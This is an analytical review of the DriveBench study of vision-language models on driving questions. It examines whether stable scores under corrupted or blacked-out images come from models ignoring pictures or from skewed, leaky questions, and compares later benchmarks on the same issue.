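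The other six models' scores dropped sharply. Of the eight models that scored above 50% with clean images, five lost at least 20 points with black images. All six except LLaVA-NeXT ended up well below 33%, so they must have chosen the rarer options too often or declined to answer some questions.

Closely related models were on opposite sides of this split. The two versions of Qwen2-VL were one point apart with clean images and 33 points apart with black ones, and Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 differed even more. A model's clean score was therefore a poor predictor of its score without images.

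The results look more uniform in the main paper, because Xie and colleagues include only seven of the twelve models in its accuracy table. Perception scores stayed about the same for four of those seven. The five models they left out include InternVL2, Oryx and DriveLM-Agent, which lost 33, 32 and 17 points. In the January version, Xie and colleagues explain that they report only models that beat random guessing with clean images. But InternVL2 and DriveLM-Agent met that standard on both kinds of question, while Qwen2-VL 72B, which is in the table, did not meet it on behavior.

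The behavior results are little help in judging the effect of removing images, because most models did no better than chance even with them. The average with clean images was 25.0%, the same as random guessing. DriveLM-Agent was the clearest exception, falling from 44.0% to 25.5% when images were removed. It may have used what it saw or recognized pictures from its training data. Phi-3.5 also beat 25%, but did slightly better without images.

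LLaVA-NeXT's behavior results are uncertain because the scores differ between the main paper and the supplement. They are 33.5% with clean images and 24.0% with black ones in the main paper, but 23.0% and 15.0% in the supplement. The score drops by at least eight points in both versions.

Accuracy and the judge score sometimes moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so whether a model appears to get worse without images can depend on the measure. When the images were removed, InternVL2's accuracy on the perception questions fell by 33 points, but its judge score rose from 46.60 to 52.46. On the behavior questions, Qwen2-VL 72B gained 13.5 points in accuracy and lost almost 12 in judge score.

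### People and models under each corruption

The table compares human accuracy on the perception questions, as measured by Xie and colleagues, with the mean accuracy of the 12 models. Both are percentages.

| Images | People | Mean of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.3 | 49.9 |
| Brightness | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Dark | 53.3 | 48.2 |
| Snow | 80.0 | 48.5 |
| Fog | 33.3 | 50.2 |
| Rain | 80.0 | 51.2 |
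| Lens Obstacle | 66.7 | 49.3 |
| Water Splash | 73.3 | 49.8 |
| Camera Crash | 80.0 | 41.4 |
| Frame Lost | 40.0 | 36.8 |
| Saturate | 46.7 | 49.4 |
| Motion Blur | 80.0 | 49.8 |
| Zoom Blur | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| Bit Error | 60.0 | 46.0 |
| Color Quantization | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| H.265 Compression | 53.3 | 50.5 |
| Black | Not tested | 35.4 |

People scored about 93% on clean images and averaged 60.9% over the 15 corruptions. The models' average fell much less, from 49.9% to 47.6%. Even with corrupted images, people did about as well as the best model did with clean ones (Qwen2-VL 72B, at 60.0%).

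Most of the models' small loss came from the two corruptions that remove pictures. Across the other 13, the models averaged 48.9%, one point below their average on clean images. Under Frame Lost they averaged 36.8%, almost as low as when every image was black. In fog, where people did worst, the models averaged slightly higher than on clean images.

Some models' scores did fall sharply when the frames were damaged but still showed a picture. Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 33.0% with darkened frames and to 36.0% with bit errors, and Oryx fell from 51.0% to 36.0% with zoom blur. On the behavior questions, InternVL2 fell from 27.5% to 9.0% with brightened frames, which is lower than its 21.5% with black frames.

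GPT-4o's results for dropped frames are harder to explain. On the single-picture perception questions, dropping frames leaves some pictures clean and makes the rest black. GPT-4o scored about 59% in both the clean and black conditions, so it should have scored about 59% on any mixture of the two. It scored 50.0% under Camera Crash and 51.5% under Frame Lost. Either its answers varied more between runs than the low temperature setting would suggest, or the black pictures reached it in a different form in these conditions. Differences of several points between two conditions should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

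The human scores are much less precise because they come from only 15 keyframes. The models answered all 200 questions in every condition, but people answered partly different questions in each, so some of the differences in human scores between corruptions may come from harder questions. This could explain why people did so much worse with altered colors than in snow.

Xie and colleagues don't state how many people took part. All 32 human accuracies in the supplement, 16 for each kind of question, are exact multiples of one fifteenth. One answer to each of 15 questions would produce this pattern, whereas averages over several people would usually fall between those multiples. The human baseline thus probably consists of 15 answers for each condition and kind of question, given by one person or divided among several. That makes 225 perception answers across all the corruptions, of which 137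 were correct. This is enough to show that people did worse with damaged pictures, but not enough to rank the corruptions.

People's drop to 40.0% under Frame Lost fits what is known about that condition. If five in six of the relevant pictures were black and people guessed among the three options for those, they would get about 43%. On the behavior questions, people lost less, falling from 66.7% with clean images to an average of 54.7% with corrupted ones. They scored 73.3% both in rain and with fewer colors, one more correct answer out of 15 than with clean images.

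The judge's scores for people cannot be fairly compared with its scores for the models. In the January version, Xie and colleagues note that people gave only a choice, while the judge also rewards explanations. The rubric for the perception questions gives 50 points for the right choice and, without an explanation, nothing for the other criteria. The most people could score was therefore 50, and they scored 47.67 with clean images. The models' perception scores in the same table also include open-ended questions, which people did not answer. People's score for corrupted images is uncertain, because the main table gives 38.32 but the supplement's scores for the 15 corruptions average 32.4.

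For behavior, the main paper reports the same human result as a judge score of 69.51 in one table and an accuracy of 69.5% in another. The supplement reports a judge score of 65.00 and an accuracy of 66.67%. The supplement's accuracy is more plausible because it matches 10 correct answers out of 15, while no number of correct answers out of 15 gives 69.5%.

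## The view that the models answer from the question and from general knowledge

Xie and colleagues think the scores stay stable when the picture is damaged because the models make little use of it. In their view, a model combines the text of the question with what it learned about roads in training and gives a plausible answer whether or not the picture shows anything useful.

The evidence for this view is strongest on the multiple-choice perception questions, where the text includes the object's position. GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL 7B kept their accuracy on these questions when the images were black, and beat the 50% that a model gets by always choosing "Going Ahead".

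### How a position can suggest a movement

The tag for the object at (0.5443, 0.5639) in the back camera shows how this could work. The camera's name places the object behind the ego vehicle. The first coordinate puts it near the horizontal center of the picture, which on a straight road is roughly where the ego vehicle's lane would be. The second puts it a little below the vertical center, where a car's camera usually shows the road some distance away. An object there is probably a car following in the same lane, and such cars are usually going straight.

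GPT-4o reasoned in much the same way in an example from Xie and colleagues, who say the Bit Error corruption had completely destroyed the object in the picture. The model wrote that the object was slightly to the right of the center, which only repeats the coordinates, and that this "suggests it is aligned with the road". It concluded that the object was going ahead. With the clean picture, GPT-4o chose the same option but referred to the lane, the road markings and the absence of any turning movement.

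Qwen2-VL 72B also chose "Going Ahead" for this object when the picture was black. It explained that there were "no visible indicators of turning or stopping", which is true of any black picture. With the clean picture, it identified the object as a car but wrongly placed it in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, even though the picture came from the back camera.

In the January version, Xie and colleagues argue that GPT-4o relies heavily on a vehicle's position even when it has a clean picture. It chose "Turn left" for a vehicle 19% of the way across the front camera's picture and "Turn right" for one 70% of the way across the back camera's picture, but each vehicle was turning the opposite way. These mistakes could also be errors of perspective. When a car faces the camera, its driver's right is on the left of the picture, so GPT-4o may have used the picture to identify which way the vehicles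 were heading, then described it from the camera's side instead of the driver's.

Xie and colleagues attribute the answers to text cues and general knowledge, which are hard to separate. A model can infer movement from coordinates, for example, only if it has already learned how traffic behaves. In January, they proposed that advanced models depend more on text cues and weaker ones more on general knowledge. The ICCV version omits this distinction. The perception results only partly fit the January proposal. The two LLaVA-1.5 models gave the same answer everywhere, but Qwen2-VL 72B, one of the strongest models with clean images, fell to 23.5% with black images.

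The open-ended tasks give some further support. Two of the three kinds of planning question contain a tag, while the prediction question asks about the whole scene without one. If models answer from tags, their planning scores should fall less than their prediction scores when the images are black. The average model kept 91% of its planning score and 60% of its prediction score. But GPT-4o lost only about two points on prediction, where the question gave no position. Its prediction score must have come from general knowledge, lenient scoring or both. Xie and colleagues give only one planning score per model and condition, so readers can't compare the tagged planning questions with the untagged ones.

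### Where Qwen2-VL 7B placed its guesses

To show that the text affects the answers, Xie and colleagues mapped Qwen2-VL 7B's choices when every image was black. The map has one panel per camera and shows each object as a point at the position given in its question, colored by the option the model chose. Since the images were all black, differences between answers can only come from the text or from chance. They write that the model can "potentially" guess from the text, but they don't calculate how well an object's position predicts the model's choice or the correct answer.

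A model that always chose "going ahead" scored 50.0%, so exactly 100 of the 200 objects were going ahead. Qwen2-VL 7B answered 113 questions correctly with black images, so at least 13 of its correct answers must have been turns, chosen without seeing the object. The same calculation gives at least 17 for Phi-3.5 and 19 for GPT-4o.

These numbers are small, but they are unlikely to be due to luck. If a model normally chose "Going Ahead" and switched to a turn at random on some questions, half of the switches would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The other half would help only if the model also picked the right direction, so on balance it would lose accuracy. All three models gained accuracy, which means the text gave them some information about which objects were turning.

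### Replacing the coordinates with a red box

The red-box experiment in the ICCV supplement tests this more directly because Xie and colleagues removed the coordinate tag from the question. With a black picture and no tag, Qwen2-VL 7B chose "Going Ahead" every time and scored 50.0%. With the tag, it scored 56.5%, or 13 more correct answers out of 200.

The red-box test also rules out the order of the answer options as a cue. That order varies between questions and might influence a model without a picture, but the options were still there in the test and the model's choice didn't change. The test can't separate the effect of the camera's name from that of the coordinates, because both were removed from the question together.

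The table shows this experiment alongside another from the supplement, in which the model also received earlier frames. Accuracy is in percent.

| How the model learns which object is meant | Frames | Clean | Black | Correct answers lost, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera name and coordinates | Current only | 59.0 | 56.5 | 5 |
| Red box | Current only | 56.0 | 50.0 | 12 |
| Camera name and coordinates | Current and two earlier | 61.0 | 51.5 | 19 |

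The first two rows partly support Xie and colleagues' explanation. When the picture went black, the model lost only five correct answers with the coordinates, compared with 12 without them. The coordinates made up for much of the missing picture, which is why the score looked so stable. But the model still made some use of the pictures, since it would have lost no correct answers in either case if it had ignored them.

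Xie and colleagues also ran the red-box test with all 15 corruptions and described performance as "largely unchanged". The table lists the conditions in order of accuracy with the box.

| Images | Red box | Camera name and coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| Motion Blur | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| Clean | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Rain | 55.5 | 59.0 |
| Water Splash | 55.5 | 59.0 |
| Saturate | 55.5 | 59.0 |
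| H.265 Compression | 55.5 | 59.0 |
| Lens Obstacle | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| Camera Crash | 54.5 | 58.0 |
| Dark | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Fog | 52.0 | 59.5 |
| Black | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Snow | 49.5 | 60.0 |
| Bit Error | 49.0 | 54.5 |
| Frame Lost | 48.5 | 56.0 |
| Zoom Blur | 48.5 | 55.0 |
| Color Quantization | 48.5 | 57.0 |

Accuracy averaged 52.9% across the corruptions, about three points below the clean score. That loss is about half of what the pictures had added, since the clean score is only six points above the score with black pictures. The loss also varied widely between corruptions. Eight left accuracy within two points of the clean score, while five others (Snow, Bit Error, Frame Lost, Zoom Blur and Color Quantization) pushed it slightly below what the model scored by always choosing "Going Ahead", so the pictures no longer helped.

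This pattern suggests that Qwen2-VL 7B did use its pictures, and that some corruptions removed information it was using. The coordinates then hid most of the loss. In snow, for example, the model scored 60.0% with coordinates and 49.5% with the box. Four of the five damaging corruptions also produced the four lowest scores with coordinates, but the differences there were small and easy to dismiss as noise.

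The corruption may also have damaged the box. Xie and colleagues don't say whether they drew it before or after corrupting the picture. If they drew it before, snow could have covered it, zoom blur could have smeared it, and a reduced set of colors could have changed its red. The model might then have seen several cars without knowing which one the question meant. The low scores would still show that the model depended on the picture, but the cause might be the damaged box rather than a poor view of the car. A run with the box drawn over the corrupted image would help distinguish these explanations.

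### Adding two earlier frames

A model might guess because a single picture gives it too little information. When Xie and colleagues added the two previous keyframes, which cover about one second of driving, Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.0% with clean images. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 51.5% in the text-only condition, where the extra frames were black too.

Xie and colleagues conclude that their finding still holds, because the model scored 51.5% without any visual information. But always choosing "Going Ahead" would have scored 50%. The model answered only three more questions correctly than that, down from 13 more with a single black frame. The gap in score between clean and black images grew from 2.5 points to 9.5.

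The drop with black images is odd because the text of the questions stayed the same and only the number of black images changed. The longer series of black images may have led the model to choose "Going Ahead" more often or to decline more questions. Either way, it did not use the coordinates very reliably. It is unclear whether other models would react the same way.

### Objects that the pictures don't show

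When a question has no tag, the model has to answer from the pictures or from general knowledge of typical streets. The open-ended perception question, which asks for the important objects in the scene, has no tag. Xie and colleagues print four models' answers to it for one scene under Frame Lost and for another under Water Splash.

In the Frame Lost scene, the reference answer lists three trucks and an SUV. LLaVA-NeXT named three trucks, a fire hydrant, a stop sign and a traffic light. DriveLM-Agent named a white truck, two white sedans, described in identical words, and a red light. According to Xie and colleagues, both models invented objects not visible in the remaining pictures, while GPT-4o named only visible ones.

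LLaVA-NeXT's answer, however, probably mixed real objects with invented ones. One of its trucks was from Ryder, a rental company, and Qwen2-VL also named a Ryder truck. Two models are unlikely to have invented the same brand, so the truck was presumably in one of the surviving pictures. A mixture is harder for a passenger to catch than pure invention, because confirming one item would make the others seem more believable.

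Under Water Splash, the answers became vaguer. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT listed vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians without saying where most of them were. GPT-4o listed vehicles and traffic signals and added that the road was wet. DriveLM-Agent named only cars. Three of the four answers included traffic lights and two included pedestrians, although Xie and colleagues write that most included both. They say neither was visible.

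The scene did contain a red light and a person on a bicycle, according to the reference answer. The models may have guessed correctly, since these are common in cities, or they may have made out a faint red spot or a shape through the droplets. The wet road could also be a guess, or the model could have inferred it from the simulated water on the lens. It isn't possible to tell which from the wording alone. Xie and colleagues' explanation is plausible here because the answers lack detail, and "pedestrians, who may cross the road" would fit almost any street.

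Newer models also describe pictures that they don't have. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images, in 20 categories that included medicine and science. All the models often answered as if they could see an image, and under some conditions most of them did so 90–100% of the time. Invented observations are therefore not limited to driving or to the models of 2024, though this result doesn't show that models ignore a usable picture when they have one.

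### Equal scores and equal answers

Stable scores do not by themselves show that the models ignore the pictures, because two sets of answers can have the same accuracy and still be very different. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no driving questions. On questions about bad weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7%. PaliGemma was right 67.8% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 65.8% when it was no. SmolVLM tended to answer no, so it was right 43.8% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 85.8% when it was no.

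The same could be true of one model's answers with clean and black images. Qwen2-VL 7B answered 118 of the DriveBench perception questions correctly with clean images and 113 with black ones. From these totals alone, the number it got right both times could be anywhere from 31 to 113. If it was 113, the picture affected the correctness of only five answers. If it was 31, the picture affected 169, and the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Neither extreme is likely, but the actual number can't be calculated from the published accuracy.

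Comparing the answers one by one would narrow this down, especially for the 100 turning objects, which a model can't get right by defaulting to "Going Ahead". If Qwen2-VL 7B identified mostly the same turns with and without the picture, the text would explain its success well. If it identified different ones, the picture must have changed its answers even though the total stayed about the same. Repeated mistakes would also help, because a model that wrongly chose "Turn left" for the same objects in both runs was probably following the coordinates each time.

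Such a comparison has to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose a model chooses "Going Ahead" for 80% of the questions in each run and each of the turns for 10%. Even if the two runs were independent, they would agree on about 66% of the questions. Answers can also vary between runs on the same images, so a second run with clean images is needed to measure that variation.

Luck also makes a single correct answer hard to interpret. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examines a rule that flags a question if at least one model answers it correctly without the image. With five models, the rule flagged 61.0% of the paper's multiple-choice questions, but it would have flagged 69.9% if the models had only guessed. DriveBench's perception questions have only three options, so at least one of five guessing models would be right on 87% of them. A correct answer given without the image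 is therefore weak evidence that the text revealed it, unless the model gives that answer consistently.

Sorting questions by what they require can reveal effects that an average hides. *GeoPID* (2026) labeled questions about science diagrams by whether the text was enough to answer them. When the diagram was replaced with a blank image, the models' scores fell by 3.9 points on questions where the text was enough and by 35.4 points on questions that required the picture. A benchmark made up mostly of the first kind would show a small loss even for models that used pictures whenever they needed them. On DriveBench, a similar division could separate questions about objects whose position strongly suggests a movement from questions about objects whose position suggests very little.

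The kind of answer that keeps a score up without images also matters. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a test of three models with all images removed. Many of the scores that held up came from constant answers that happened to match frequent labels. Qwen2-VL 7B answered this way when given the red box on a black picture, but not when given the coordinates, so it reached similar scores of 50% and 56.5% in different ways.

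Identical answers don't prove that a model reached them the same way. It might recognize a car going straight in a clean picture, then guess the same thing from the car's coordinates when the picture is black. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compared each answer with the answer to the same question without its image. It treated the result only as an indirect sign of whether the model had relied on the image, because the output alone can't show this. It then tested whether the same information could be recovered from the model's internal activity.

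Image damage can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right, even when accuracy doesn't fall. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on images affected by glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. They used an uncertainty score that takes into account how much the important parts of the image contribute to the answer. They then measured how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For DriveFusionQA, a model trained on driving questions, accuracy on a set of nuScenes questions rose slightly under all four kinds of damage, from 35.3% to between 36.3% and 37.7%, but the separation measure fell from 61.6 to between 54.9 and 59.7. Mammen and colleagues concluded that models can still make some use of damaged pictures, a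 milder view than that of Xie and colleagues.

No comparison of individual answers appears to be public for DriveBench itself. Xie and colleagues list the questions and tables of scores in their toolkit's readme, but no model answers. The maps come closest, since each point is one answer, but the map of Qwen2-VL 7B covers only the black images. The supplement has maps for seven other models and for the correct answers, but Xie and colleagues don't state which image condition the models' maps show, and they leave out replies that didn't match one of the options. Comparing individual answers would be fairly easy, because the questions are public and anyone can download Qwen2-VL 7B.

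Gangisetty and colleagues have published the nearest equivalent for driving. They took 24 clear-weather pictures, made versions of each with fog, rain and snow, and counted how often a model's answer to the same question changed. They report that the models responded only to a limited extent. This supports the view that driving models rely too little on the picture, and the evidence comes from individual answers instead of totals. But changing the weather alters a picture much less than blacking it out, and the right answer to some questions stays the same in the rain. A model that doesn't change its answer to such a question may have used the picture and been correct both times.

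## The view that skewed and leaky questions produce the stable scores

On this view, the stable scores come mainly from the test, because a model can keep its score without images only if the questions allow it. Common answers earn many points, and the text helps with some of the others. A model that uses its pictures well could then get the same score as one that ignores them. Xie and colleagues partly agree, writing that the apparent resilience often comes from imbalanced datasets and poor evaluation methods, as well as from biased models.

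### A dataset in which most things go straight

The ego vehicle is going straight in 628 of the 799 behavior questions (78.6%) in DriveLM's validation set and in 3,211 of the 4,072 (78.9%) in its training set. The perception questions are even more lopsided. According to Xie and colleagues, always answering "Going ahead" to questions about movement can give an accuracy of more than 90%.

A model trained on such data may learn the common answer instead of learning to read the picture. To check for this, Xie and colleagues tested DriveLM-Agent with black pictures (all pixels set to zero) and with the image encoder's output set to zero. The table compares the resulting accuracies, in percent, with the model's accuracies on DriveBench, where they used only black pictures.

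| Questions | With pictures | Encoder output zeroed | Pixels zeroed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM perception | 95.6 | 90.7 | 64.9 | 27.6 |
| DriveLM behavior | 58.8 | 35.9 | 28.2 | 23.4 |
| DriveBench perception | 40.0 | Not reported | 23.0 | 33.3 |
| DriveBench behavior | 44.0 | Not reported | 25.5 | 25.0 |

On DriveLM's perception questions, the model lost only five points when the language model received no visual signal. Always giving the most common answer, "Going ahead", would have scored nearly as high as the model's 95.6%. Its score fell much more with black pictures, so it did not always default to that answer when the picture was useless.

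On the behavior questions, it lost 23 points with one method and 31 with the other, even though the ego vehicle nearly always goes straight. This is probably because the options also include speed. The most common combination in the training data, going straight and not moving, accounts for only 879 of 4,072 answers (22%).

In the January version, Xie and colleagues wrote that always choosing "Going Straight" could give an accuracy above 70%. That would work only if few of the wrong options also had the car going straight. DriveLM-Agent had thousands of training examples to learn this shortcut from, but it scored only 35.9% without visual features. So the model kept its score on questions where the common answer was enough, but lost most of its advantage over guessing on the others.

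DriveLM-Agent's perception score also fell from 95.6% on DriveLM to 40.0% on DriveBench, where the answers are more balanced. Always choosing "Going ahead" would have scored ten points higher than the model did on DriveBench. The change in how the questions give coordinates may have contributed to the drop, but its size suggests that the original mix of answers accounted for much of the DriveLM score.

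Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, a set of driving videos with written descriptions of what the car is doing. Most of the descriptions say the car is stopping or driving forward. Only four of the phrases that occur more than 80 times describe a turn. The imbalance is greater than their chart suggests, because they counted "is stopped", "is not moving", "is stationary" and "has stopped" separately. They inferred from the counts that guessing would work well, but they did not test a model on BDD-X without the video.

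### What the rebalancing left in place

Xie and colleagues reduced the imbalance when they selected questions for DriveBench, but they did not remove it. "Going ahead" is still the correct answer to half of the perception questions. On the behavior questions, the share of cars going straight fell from 79% to about 56%. (The counts in their chart add up to 206, although there are only 200 questions.) They kept these answers the most common because going straight is also the most common behavior on real roads.

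The two LLaVA-1.5 models could score 50.0% on perception with a constant answer because that answer was correct for half the questions. If the three answers had been equally common, the models would have scored 33.3%, which readers would have recognized as the level of random guessing. At 50%, they look moderately capable and perfectly robust, and they are two of the six models that kept their accuracy without images.

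Balanced accuracy would avoid this. It is the mean of the separate accuracies for objects going ahead, turning left and turning right. A model that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other two, so it scores 33.3%, however common that answer is. Balanced accuracy would not stop models from guessing turns from an object's coordinates, though.

### How much of the advantage remains without pictures

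Part of every score comes from guessing, and that part can't fall when the pictures disappear. The retained gain leaves it out:

retained gain = (accuracy with black images − baseline) / (accuracy with clean images − baseline)

A result of 100% means that the model did just as well without images, and 0% means that it fell to the baseline. For DriveBench's perception questions, the baseline can be random guessing, at 33.3%, or the constant answer, at 50%. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 59.0% with clean images and 56.5% with black ones. It kept 23.2 of its 25.7 points above random guessing, or 90%, but 6.5 of its 9 points above the constant answer, or 72%.

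The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Xie and colleagues published, including those from their two additional experiments with Qwen2-VL 7B.

| Model | Clean | Black | Retained gain over random guessing | Retained gain over constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 102% | 106% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 109% | 131% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 90% | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B with two earlier frames | 61.0 | 51.5 | 66% | 14% |
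| Qwen2-VL 7B with a red box | 56.0 | 50.0 | 74% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, both sizes | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100% | Undefined |

The choice of baseline matters most for the red-box test. Without a picture, the model seems to keep three quarters of its ability when measured against random guessing, but none when measured against the constant answer. The second result is correct, since the model chose "Going ahead" every time. For LLaVA-1.5, random guessing as the baseline gives a perfect result, while the constant answer gives zero divided by zero because the model had no advantage to lose. The constant answer is the better baseline here because a model can reach 50% without knowing anything about the particular scene.

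GPT-4o and Phi-3.5 stay above 100% with either baseline, so the skew alone can't explain their results. The coordinates probably helped as well.

These ratios have wide margins of error. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. With 200 questions and an accuracy between 50% and 60%, that is about 7 points. GPT-4o's 59.0% with clean images could thus reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 52% to 66%, and its advantage over the constant answer could be anywhere from 2 to 16 points. Qwen2-VL 7B's retained gain is similarly uncertain. If its black-image score stayed at 56.5%, its retained gain would be 41% with a clean score of 66% and 93% with a clean score of 57%, instead of 72%.

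The interval for Qwen2-VL 7B's score with black images runs from just under 50% to 63%, so it barely includes the score from always giving the same answer. The evidence that the text helped is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because switching at random from that answer to a turn would lower the score on average.

Because the model answered the same questions both times, the uncertainty in the loss depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. Qwen2-VL 7B had a net loss of five correct answers, or 2.5 points. If the pictures made a difference on only five questions, the interval is about 2 points either way. If 41 answers changed, with 23 losses and 18 gains, it is about 6 points either way. Halving any of these intervals would take about 800 questions of the same kind.

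### Behavior scores that had nowhere to fall

Retained gain isn't meaningful for most models on the behavior questions. For example, GPT-4o scores 25.5% with clean images, which is only one more correct answer out of 200 than random guessing would give. It scores 24.0% with black images, so its retained gain is −200%.

Guessing scores 25% on average, with a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, so a model has to score above 31% to clearly beat it. According to the ICCV supplement, only three of the 12 models did so with clean images.

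| Model | Behavior, clean | Behavior, black | Retained gain over random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM-Agent | 44.0 | 25.5 | 3% |
| Phi-3.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 | 130% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 32.5 | 33.0 | 107% |

LLaVA-1.5 13B scored between 31.0% and 34.0% in all 17 conditions, so it was probably following a fixed habit here too. DriveLM-Agent scored furthest above chance on clean frames and lost nearly all of that margin without them. Most of the other models were no better than chance even on clean frames, so their stable scores are not evidence of robustness or of hidden guessing.

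The questions only partly explain the stable scores. People answered two thirds of them correctly from clean pictures, so the pictures evidently contain useful clues about speed and steering that most models did not use.

### Which questions made it into the test

The way Xie and colleagues chose their questions may also have made the questions easier to answer without a picture. In the January version, they say their selection "prioritizes instances" that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, reasoning that a correct answer meant a single frame contained enough visual clues. They leave this out of the ICCV version and say only that they removed cases that were confusing even for people at first glance. Neither version gives the number of cases removed.

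They print four of the removed cases, all showing vehicles making a turn. GPT-4o had answered "Going Ahead" for three of them. In one, the only sign of the turn was the car's turn signal. Removing such cases is reasonable if the aim is to test what a model can see in one frame. But it also removes turns that look like ordinary driving, where a guess is most likely to fail.

A correct answer from GPT-4o is also weak evidence that the image was useful, because GPT-4o was right just as often with black images. If it had answered some of the candidate questions from their coordinates, the selection would have favored questions whose coordinates reveal the answer. That would raise scores with both clean and black images and shrink the difference between them.

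This effect was probably limited. GPT-4o got 82 of the 200 perception questions wrong with clean images, so the selection can't have been strict. Xie and colleagues also deliberately kept some questions it got wrong, when people could answer correctly and GPT-4o seemed to rely on the object's position in the frame. A strong preference for questions that suited GPT-4o should also have put it ahead of the other models, but Qwen2-VL 7B equaled its score and Qwen2-VL 72B beat it by a point. Rerunning the test on questions that people selected would show how much the selection mattered.

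If DriveLM-Agent trained on DriveBench's keyframes, it could have memorized the answer paired with an object's exact coordinates and repeated it without seeing the image. It scored 23.0% on perception questions when the images were black, which is strong evidence that it didn't do this.

### Wrong options that reveal the right one

Questions can leak their answers even when every answer is equally common. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed this at Zoox, a self-driving taxi company, in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. They used ten-second clips of traffic seen from above, each labelled with what one road user was doing, such as changing lanes or turning, with equal numbers of each label. Google's Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a correct answer, then wrote three wrong options.

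In a quick check without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38.1% of the questions correctly and Qwen2-VL 7B answered 29.6%, only modestly above the 25% expected from random guessing. Kulgod and colleagues found a larger problem when they trained a smaller version, Qwen2-VL 2B, on the questions, and it scored 91.9% with blank video. The small model had apparently learned to recognize patterns in the wording of the wrong options, although the team had found no obvious giveaways when they looked through a sample.

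They solved this by taking each question's wrong options from the correct answers for other clips that showed different movements, changing only the name of the road user. Every option had therefore been written as a correct answer, so style no longer revealed the right one. In their best version, they also removed the options from many of the early training questions, so the model had to produce the answer itself, and they trained the image encoder along with the language model.

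| Source of wrong options | Training of Qwen2-VL 2B | With video | Video blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | None | 29.2 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Standard | 93.8 | 91.9 |
| Other clips | Standard | 75.7 | 27.9 |
| Other clips | Options removed early, image encoder also trained | 92.1 | 29.9 |

The last column leaves out questions that offer "not visible" as an option, since that is a sensible answer when the video is blank. By this measure, changing the options cut the blind score from 66.9 points above random guessing to 2.9. The score with video also fell at first, from 93.8% to 75.7%, which suggests the model had been relying on the options instead of learning to interpret the clips. Kulgod and colleagues tested only one small model on one task, and note that Gemini may have produced unusual wording because it had little exposure to overhead views of traffic.

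This particular leak can't explain DriveBench's perception results, because every perception question has the same three options. The experiment is more useful as a warning that tests can miss a leak when the model hasn't trained on similar questions. Before training, Qwen2-VL 2B scored below random guessing without video, so the questions seemed free of leaks. Most of the models in DriveBench never trained on its kind of question, so their scores with black images may understate how easily the questions can be answered without seeing the scene.

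Another driving benchmark, *WaymoQA* (2025), does better on this test. Without visual input, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a later model in the Qwen series, answered 39.7% of the questions correctly before training on the dataset and 40.5% after. With visual input, training raised its score from 62.4% to 72.9% on image questions and from 63.8% to 72.8% on video questions. Simple rules, such as always choosing the same option, scored between 23.4% and 26.0%, against 25% for random guessing.

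Without pictures, the model keeps a little under 40% of its gain over random guessing before training and about 32% after it. Some answers can still be guessed from general knowledge, but a model of the same size and family as DriveBench's Qwen2-VL 7B loses more than 20 points without pictures. This fits the view that DriveBench's questions caused much of the stability, although the newer model may also use its pictures better. *WaymoQA* also shows how much a score depends on the wrong options. When newly written wrong options replaced the originals on a subset of questions, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 75.0%.

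### Comparing leaks across traffic benchmarks

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, measured the problem in four sets of multiple-choice questions about videos of traffic accidents. They used two simple formulas:

Blind Gap = accuracy without video − accuracy of random guessing

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

The two add up to a model's whole advantage over random guessing. The retained gain over random guessing is the Blind Gap divided by that sum. Reporting the two separately avoids dividing by a sum that may be close to zero.

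The first four rows of the table give their averages for four VLMs with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last two rows come from applying the same formulas to the averages of the 12 models in DriveBench.

| Benchmark | Without video or images | With video or images | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.3 | 48.6 | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.9 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
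| AccidentBench | 30.0 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| TrafficQA | 30.9 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| DriveBench perception | 35.4 | 49.9 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| DriveBench behavior | 23.5 | 25.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

MM-AU is an extreme case of leaky questions. Each question asks for the cause of the accident, and one answer phrase is correct 234 times in the dataset. All four VLMs did worse with the video than without it, and the one that Korkut and colleagues tested with more frames did even worse with them. A language model that can't process video scored 51.5%, higher than the VLMs' average with video.

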